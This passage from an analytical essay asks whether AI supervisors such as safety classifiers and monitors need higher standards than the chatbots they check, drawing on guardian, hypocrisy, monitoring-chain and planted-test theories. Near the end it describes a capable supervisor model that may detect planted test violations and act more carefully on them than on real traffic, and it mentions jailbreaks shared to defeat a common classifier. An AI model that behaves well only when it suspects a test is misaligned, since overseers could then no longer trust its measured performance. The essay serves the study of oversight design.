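3. People should want more evidence that something works when its faults would do more harm.
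4. Therefore, people should want more evidence about a supervisor that checks many outputs than about a system that handles few.

The argument supports stronger assurance for supervisors, which is cheap to provide because a test costs about the same however widely a company uses the supervisor. Suppose a week of testing removes a fault that causes an error in one output in 10,000. That prevents one error a day at a firm with 10,000 daily outputs, and 1,000 a day at a firm with 10 million.

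This argument is weakened by the fact that the supervised system usually has the same reach as its supervisor. If one classifier checks one chatbot, both handle the same traffic, and the argument applies equally to the chatbot. The argument is most convincing when a company runs one supervisor over many models, and for false alarms, which, unlike misses, do harm even when the models have made no mistake. If a classifier shared by a dozen models treats "kill the process", a programmer's phrase for stopping a program, as a threat, it will block good answers from all twelve.

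A supervisor's reach is also a reason to use different supervisors for different parts of the traffic. Suppose each supervisor has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average, the faults affect 10% of the traffic whether the company uses one supervisor or ten. But the chance that they affect all of it falls from 10% with one supervisor to one in 10 billion with ten, if the faults are independent. This matters most when attackers can share a working jailbreak online and use it wherever the same classifier is running.

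### Position

A supervisor may also be the last thing standing between an error and its victim:

1. If the supervised system makes an error, the supervisor may still catch it.
2. If the supervisor misses the error, nothing else will catch it.
3. People should want the best evidence about the component whose failures nothing else can catch.
4. Therefore, a supervisor needs stronger assurance than the system it supervises.

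This is why aviation guidelines allow designers to pair a Level C working component with a Level A monitor. The argument also supports making the supervisor more independent of the system it supervises, because the supervisor is needed only when that system has failed, and it can't help if it fails for the same reason.

Critics can reply that harm occurs only when both the system and its supervisor fail. If a chatbot errs in 1% of its outputs and its supervisor misses 10% of those errors, one output in 1,000 contains an uncaught error. Halving either the chatbot's error rate or the supervisor's miss rate reduces this to one in 2,000, so the calculation gives no reason to focus on improving the supervisor rather than the chatbot.

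Engineers can usually get better evidence about a program with one narrow job, which favours holding the supervisor to a higher standard than the chatbot. That better evidence is why the two-channel bound relies on the simpler channel being possibly perfect. Attackers can also raise the chatbot's error rate. If a jailbreak works every time, the chatbot errs on 100% of the attacker's requests, and the supervisor's miss rate alone determines how many harmful answers get out.

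But the second premise is often false. A monitor that reads finished sessions may catch what an earlier check let through. Whichever check comes last needs the stronger assurance, and that check may be a person. A company that relies on a final human reviewer should test her as carefully as it tests its software.

### Role

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, quotes a passage from Plato's *Republic* about the guardians who protect and rule an ideal city. Socrates forbids them to get drunk, because a guardian is the last person who should be allowed not to know where he is. The rule is stricter than the one for other citizens, and the reason for it is the guardian's job. Modern rules for overseers follow the same reasoning:

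1. An overseer's job is to protect people or to judge them fairly.
2. Some conduct that is harmless in other people makes an overseer worse at this job, or gives others good reason to distrust her.
3. Someone who accepts a job should avoid conduct that undermines it.
4. Therefore, an overseer must obey some rules that do not bind the people she oversees.

One argument for higher standards is that people need to be able to see that an overseer is trustworthy. Under US federal law, a judge must step aside if people might reasonably question her impartiality, even if she would be fair. An auditor who owns shares in a client may examine its books honestly, but investors cannot know that. The argument mainly supports stricter rules and greater independence. It also supports fuller accountability, since written reasons let the losing side see whether the judge did her job.

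The extra rules for overseers cover only what affects their job, so their duties are not stricter in every respect. A lawyer, for example, must keep her client's secrets, a duty that the judge hearing the case does not have. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an AI system's duties depend on its role. A lonely, depressed user tells a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to, and the chatbot changes the subject and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This would be a serious failure in a program that screens people for mental illness, but could be sensible in a maths tutor.

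The purpose of a role-based rule may apply to an AI overseer even when its wording does not. Many of these rules address human weaknesses, and a classifier cannot get drunk or buy shares. Earp and colleagues leave open how far human norms should apply to AI systems, which do not tire and are probably not conscious. But a drunk guardian does not know what is happening around him, and a classifier that receives only the last message of a long conversation also lacks this information. The auditor's rule has an equivalent in the company that runs the classifier, which may lose customers when the classifier blocks their requests. Earp and colleagues call relationships between people and AI "layered" because the company that provides the AI shapes them. The demand for independence therefore applies to the company at least as much as to the classifier.

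### Standing

A person who breaks a rule seems badly placed to enforce it. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, gives the example of Ian, who keeps interrupting his partner. Ian's friend Keegan, who treats his own partner in the same way, becomes indignant. Ian can tell Keegan, "Who are you to blame me?" He could not say this to Julius, a friend without the habit, though he might still tell Julius to mind his own business. The argument is:

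1. To blame someone for breaking a norm, a person needs the moral standing to do so.
2. A person who is not committed to the norm lacks this standing.
3. Therefore, anyone who enforces a norm by blaming others must be committed to it.

Todd holds that people lose this kind of standing only when they lack commitment to the values in question. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace holds that the hypocrite's fault is treating people unequally, by shielding herself from the blame to which she exposes others. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends a similar view, that hypocrites make exceptions for themselves and so deny the moral equality that their blame depends on. Isserow and Klein hold that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority.

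All these views support an equal standard, not a higher one. Keegan can answer Ian's complaint by holding himself to the rule he applies to Ian, without having to be more polite than Ian ought to be. The argument also isn't a reason to require greater ability from overseers. Todd treats the need for good evidence as a separate condition on blame, so Keegan can't answer "Who are you to blame me?" by proving that Ian interrupted.

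An anonymous referee of Todd's article doubted that Keegan lacks anything, arguing that he is right to be indignant with Ian and is at fault only for not being indignant with himself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who always answers emails late and never blames himself for it. This is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains about someone else's one late reply. Todd concludes that the complaint must add a fault of its own. The example is persuasive about how people react, but a sceptic could say that the complaint merely draws attention to the old fault.

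Whether this applies to a program depends on what blame is. Todd writes about attitudes such as indignation, which a classifier presumably does not have. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes other accounts, by Smart and Watson, on which blaming can be a dispassionate kind of grading, and a classifier's verdict looks more like that. But Smart's grading implies that its target is morally responsible, and Perov and Perova deny that any program is. A classifier also has no commitments, so it cannot betray them. If a language model blocks another model's insults, its decisions are no less correct because it would write the same insults itself. Writing them may be a sign that it recognises insults unreliably, but that is a question of ability, which a test can settle.

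The people who run a supervisor can be hypocrites. Suppose a company's classifier stops customers from tracking people without consent, while the company tracks its own users without consent. The customers could fairly ask what right the company has to condemn them, but they could not fairly demand that it switch off the classifier, because the block protects the people they want to track. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Todd quotes, observes that a critic can lose the power to condemn even when the criticism is sound. Cohen adds a second retort, "You're involved in it yourself", which a user could make if a company suspended him for posting something its own chatbot had suggested.

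### Checking can be easier than doing

None of the four arguments requires the supervisor to be more capable than the system it supervises, and it may not need to be, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some time by hand, but a child with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. A supervisor can likewise recognise a dangerous recipe that it could not have invented.

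The comparison fails when the output does not contain the evidence needed to judge it. A chatbot needs no skill to write "take two tablets with food", but a supervisor cannot judge that advice without knowing what else the patient takes. Omissions, such as a missing warning about driving, are also hard to notice. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, guards facing the same gap in general ability had very different chances of success depending on the task, so neither checking being easy nor supervisors needing greater ability should be assumed for every task.

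A designer can sometimes make a hard check easy by requiring the supervised system to supply evidence. If a medical chatbot has to cite the drug manual page that supports each dose, a simple program can compare the chatbot's dose with the one on the page. This works only for questions the manual covers, and someone still has to check that the manual is right.

### Why the better judge does not do the work

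If a supervisor has greater ethical ability than the chatbot it checks, the simplest reason not to have it replace the chatbot is that its ability may be narrow. A newspaper's lawyer is better than its reporters at spotting libel but would not necessarily write good articles. Similarly, a classifier trained to recognise chemical weapons cannot help users write a speech.

Suppose instead that the supervisor is a language model that is better at everything than the model it supervises. A company might still use it only for checking, because reading an answer can cost less than writing one. It could also keep two models because a model is a poor judge of its own work. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated code more favourably in the conversation where they had written it. But a company with an excellent model will usually want to sell its answers. Once that model is producing answers,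 only weaker ones are left to supervise it, as when OpenAI mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the newer Astra. A rule that the supervisor must always be more capable overall would prevent a company from using its best model for anything but supervision.

### The price of stricter rules

Stricter rules prevent more violations but also block more acceptable outputs. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are violations, and its operator is choosing between two rules:

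| | Violations blocked | Acceptable outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 900 | 1,000 |
| Broad rule | 990 | 20,000 |

The broad rule prevents 90 more violations but blocks 19,000 more acceptable outputs, or about 211 for each violation prevented. That is a good trade-off if the violations are instructions for making nerve gas and a terrible one if they are mild insults. The right degree of strictness therefore depends on the harm at stake, and a program's role as a supervisor is not in itself a reason to prefer the broad rule.

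A supporter of the role argument could answer that an overseer's stricter rules apply to her own conduct. A judge, for example, may not accept gifts, and such rules place almost no burden on the public. A classifier's rule against storing the conversations it reads is similar, because it protects users without blocking any answers.

### Who guards the guardians

If every AI system needs a supervisor and the supervisor is an AI system, then the supervisor needs a supervisor, and so on without end. Perov and Perova's condition makes this worse than the traditional problem of guarding the guards, which requires only another guard each time. They require each supervisor to be better than the one below it, so the series has to stop at the best program anyone can build.

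In the *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon thinks it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The Roman poet Juvenal asked, "But who will guard the guardians?" He was writing about husbands who have their wives watched, and he thought the watchmen were no more trustworthy than the wives. Hurwicz treats the question as a problem of enforcement, which succeeds when illegal actions are less attractive than legal ones. He gives several ways this can happen without an infinite series of guards.

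Some rules can be enforced without a guard, for example by spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some people obey the rules for ethical reasons and have the power or prestige to make others obey them too. Hurwicz calls these people intervenors and thinks they exist, though they may be rare. Voters can also act as the top guardians, even though officers enforce the law on them. If the officers are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors. Even selfish officials may do the right thing. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

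He also imagines a circle, in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards in a circle have indirect control over the people who monitor them, which makes collusion easy. A straight chain, with a new monitor at each step, avoids this weakness, but Strulovici proves that it can also fail.

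In his model, each monitor can investigate the previous one or save the effort. A monitor who reports wrongdoing receives a reward, and the person accused pays a fine. The next monitor then checks whether the accusation was honest. Suppose that all the monitors investigate honestly and that an investigation exposes a false accusation half the time. The payments must then grow as follows:

1. The first monitor gets $100 for an accusation. To stop her from inventing one, the fine for a false accusation must be at least $200, because she has only a 50% chance of paying it.
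2. If the second monitor catches her, she will pay up to $200 for his silence, so his reward for reporting her must be at least $200.
3. To stop him from inventing accusations, his own fine must be at least $400, so the third monitor's reward must be at least $400 as well.

The reward doubles at each step, so after ten more monitors it exceeds $100,000. Strulovici proves that the payments must grow without limit whenever investigations are imperfect, the monitors have no ethical motives and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals. If no society can pay unlimited rewards, his answer to Juvenal's question is "no one". He takes this to show how much institutions depend on people who behave ethically, which makes Hurwicz's intervenors more important than Hurwicz suggested.

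The theorem applies more directly to the people around an AI supervisor than to the program. A testing firm that wants another contract may go easy on the company that pays it, while a classifier has no such motive. The usual problem with programs is error, and a chain of fallible checkers can still be useful. Suppose a chatbot commits 1,000 violations a day, each of which does $20 of harm, and each supervisor costs $500 a day and independently misses 10% of what reaches it. The first supervisor prevents $18,000 of harm a day, the second $1,800 and the third only $180, so the company should stop at two. The regress has no perfect solution, but in practice it ends when another check would cost more than it saves. If the supervisors share faults, each additional one catches less, and that point comes sooner.

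### Planted violations

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to motivate a monitor whom nobody has time to watch. A 2010 draft introduces the idea with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

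The payments have to be right as well. Suppose counting costs Bob effort that he values at $10, and Ann takes money on one night in ten. If she paid $24 for every correct report, Bob could say "no mismatch" every night and average $21.60 without effort, which is better than the $14 he would have left after counting. In a fuller example with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, Rahman makes each payment inversely proportional to how often it falls due. Applied to the till, with payments slightly above the minimum, this gives:

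| What Bob does | Pay when Ann took money | Pay when she did not | Average pay | Average after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports honestly | $120 | $13.33 | $24 | $14 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $120 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| Always reports no mismatch | $0 | $13.33 | $12 | $12 |

In general, if *p* is the share of nights on which Ann takes money, Bob earns *k* / *p* for correctly reporting a mismatch and *k* / (1 − *p*) for correctly reporting none. He earns *k* on average by guessing and 2*k* by counting, so he will count if *k* is more than the cost of his effort.

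The example assumes that Bob cares only about his average earnings, that counting always reveals the truth, that Ann keeps her promise and that Bob cannot learn which nights are tests. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson about the owner's secret instructions, and Strulovici makes a similar criticism. Rare tests require very large payments. If Ann took money on one night in 1,000, she would owe Bob $12,000 for catching it, although his average pay would still be $24.

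Another problem is that if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by honestly reporting the mismatch. With the payments in the table, counting is worth his while only if waiters steal on fewer than one in six of those nights. Ann could solve this by counting the till herself whenever Bob reports a mismatch she did not cause, and paying him if he is right.

Similar schemes are common. Rahman reports that US airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, that police investigators in New York dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. Anthropic also slipped dangerous commands into its testers' permission requests, but to measure the testers' attention rather than reward it.

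The method works much the same for a human reviewer of AI outputs as it does for Bob. A classifier does not get bored or want a wage, so the purpose of planting violations in its traffic is to measure how often it misses them. If it catches all of 300 planted violations, its miss rate on violations of that kind is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need it to catch about 3,000 without a miss. The company should make the planted violations harmless, for example by using a fake password, because the supervisor may let some through.

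Rahman's payments matter when a company trains a supervisor by rewarding correct verdicts. If one output in 1,000 is a violation and every correct verdict earns the same reward, a supervisor that approves everything earns 99.9% of the maximum reward. Weighting each reward inversely to how common the case is, as Ann does, removes the benefit of approving everything. A stronger penalty for misses will produce more false alarms on live traffic, so the company has to measure both misses and false alarms.

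The secrecy condition may be the hardest to meet with a capable supervisor. Astra sometimes reasoned that it might be in a test, and a supervisor built from a similar model might notice that planted violations are unusually tidy. It could then do well on them without being as careful with real ones. Rahman's work also suggests who should plant the violations. If Robinson were the owner, he would never monitor Friday, because he would be paying Friday's wages himself. An AI company that loses sales when its supervisor blocks more outputs has a similar reason not to look hard for violations that its supervisor misses, so an outside organisation should choose at least some of the tests.

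### Ashby's ethical regulator

Ashby, in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, a 2019 preprint without peer review, claims to have found the exact conditions that a regulator must meet to be effective and ethical. A regulator here means anything that controls something else, from a thermostat to a court. Mick Ashby begins with two results from cybernetics, the study of control systems. The Good Regulator Theorem holds that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, and the Law of Requisite Variety that it needs a range of responses as rich as the range of situations it may meet. He adds further conditions to make nine:

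- *Purpose*: goals in a clear order of priority.
- *Truth*: reliable information about the past and present.
- *Variety*: enough possible actions.
- *Predictability*: a model good enough to predict what each action will do.
- *Intelligence*: the ability to choose the best action.
- *Influence*: a way to affect the regulated system.
- *Ethics*: rules in a clear order of priority, which override the goals.
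- *Integrity*: protection against tampering and faults.
- *Transparency*: records that can prove afterwards that the regulator followed its rules.

Ashby claims that the first six conditions are enough for an effective regulator and that an ethical one needs all nine. The nine cover most senses of a higher standard. Truth, predictability and intelligence concern ability, and transparency concerns accountability. But a regulator only has to meet each condition well enough to do its job. None of Ashby's conditions requires it to be more ethical or more intelligent than the system it regulates, so they do not support Perov and Perova's conditions.

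Ashby's "Ethical Regulator Theorem" states that the nine conditions are necessary and sufficient. To show that they are necessary, he invites readers to cover each one on a diagram with a thumb and ask whether a regulator could do without it. This appeals to intuition, which is wrong in some cases. Ashby uses "ethical" to mean behaving acceptably, mostly by obeying laws and rules. A household circuit breaker does this without recording when it tripped. Transparency, one of the nine conditions, is needed to prove that a regulator behaved acceptably. Such proof is valuable, but a regulator can behave acceptably without it.

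To show that the conditions are sufficient, Ashby considered systems such as a jury, a cash machine and a money-laundering bank, and found none that relied on anything missing from his list. He admits that nobody can rule out an exception, and if someone finds one, he will add it to the theorem and claim sufficiency again. This makes the claim a working hypothesis, and calling it a theorem overstates how well the argument supports it.

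Ashby also calculates effectiveness by multiplying the scores for the first six conditions, each between 0 and 1. If all six are 0.9, effectiveness is about 0.53, but if one drops to 0.1, it falls to about 0.06. One very weak component can therefore ruin an otherwise good regulator. As Ashby concedes, the numbers mean little beyond this, and an earlier version of the paper multiplies only five scores, leaving out purpose. Both versions subtract ethics from variety, since an ethical regulator has fewer actions to choose from. This accounts for how strict rules limit a regulator but ignores what people gain from trusting it to obey them.

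The list is more useful as a set of questions that an inspector can use to find real weaknesses without needing a theorem. For each condition, Ashby proposes asking whether the system is adequate, whether someone could improve it and whether someone could subvert it, which makes 27 questions. For the simple program that looks up a chatbot's legal citations in a database, the truth condition would lead an inspector to ask how often the database receives new judgments. For the influence condition, she would ask whether the program can stop an answer or only attach a warning, and for integrity, whether the chatbot could add an invented case to the database.

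Ashby accepts that his method cannot show that the rules themselves are ethical. He would leave that judgment to lawmakers, have official bodies issue the rules as software modules, and switch modules when a machine crosses a border. Matthias's objection to Arkin's governor applies here too. If the law were unjust, a regulator that met all nine conditions would still enforce it accurately, resist tampering and keep good records.
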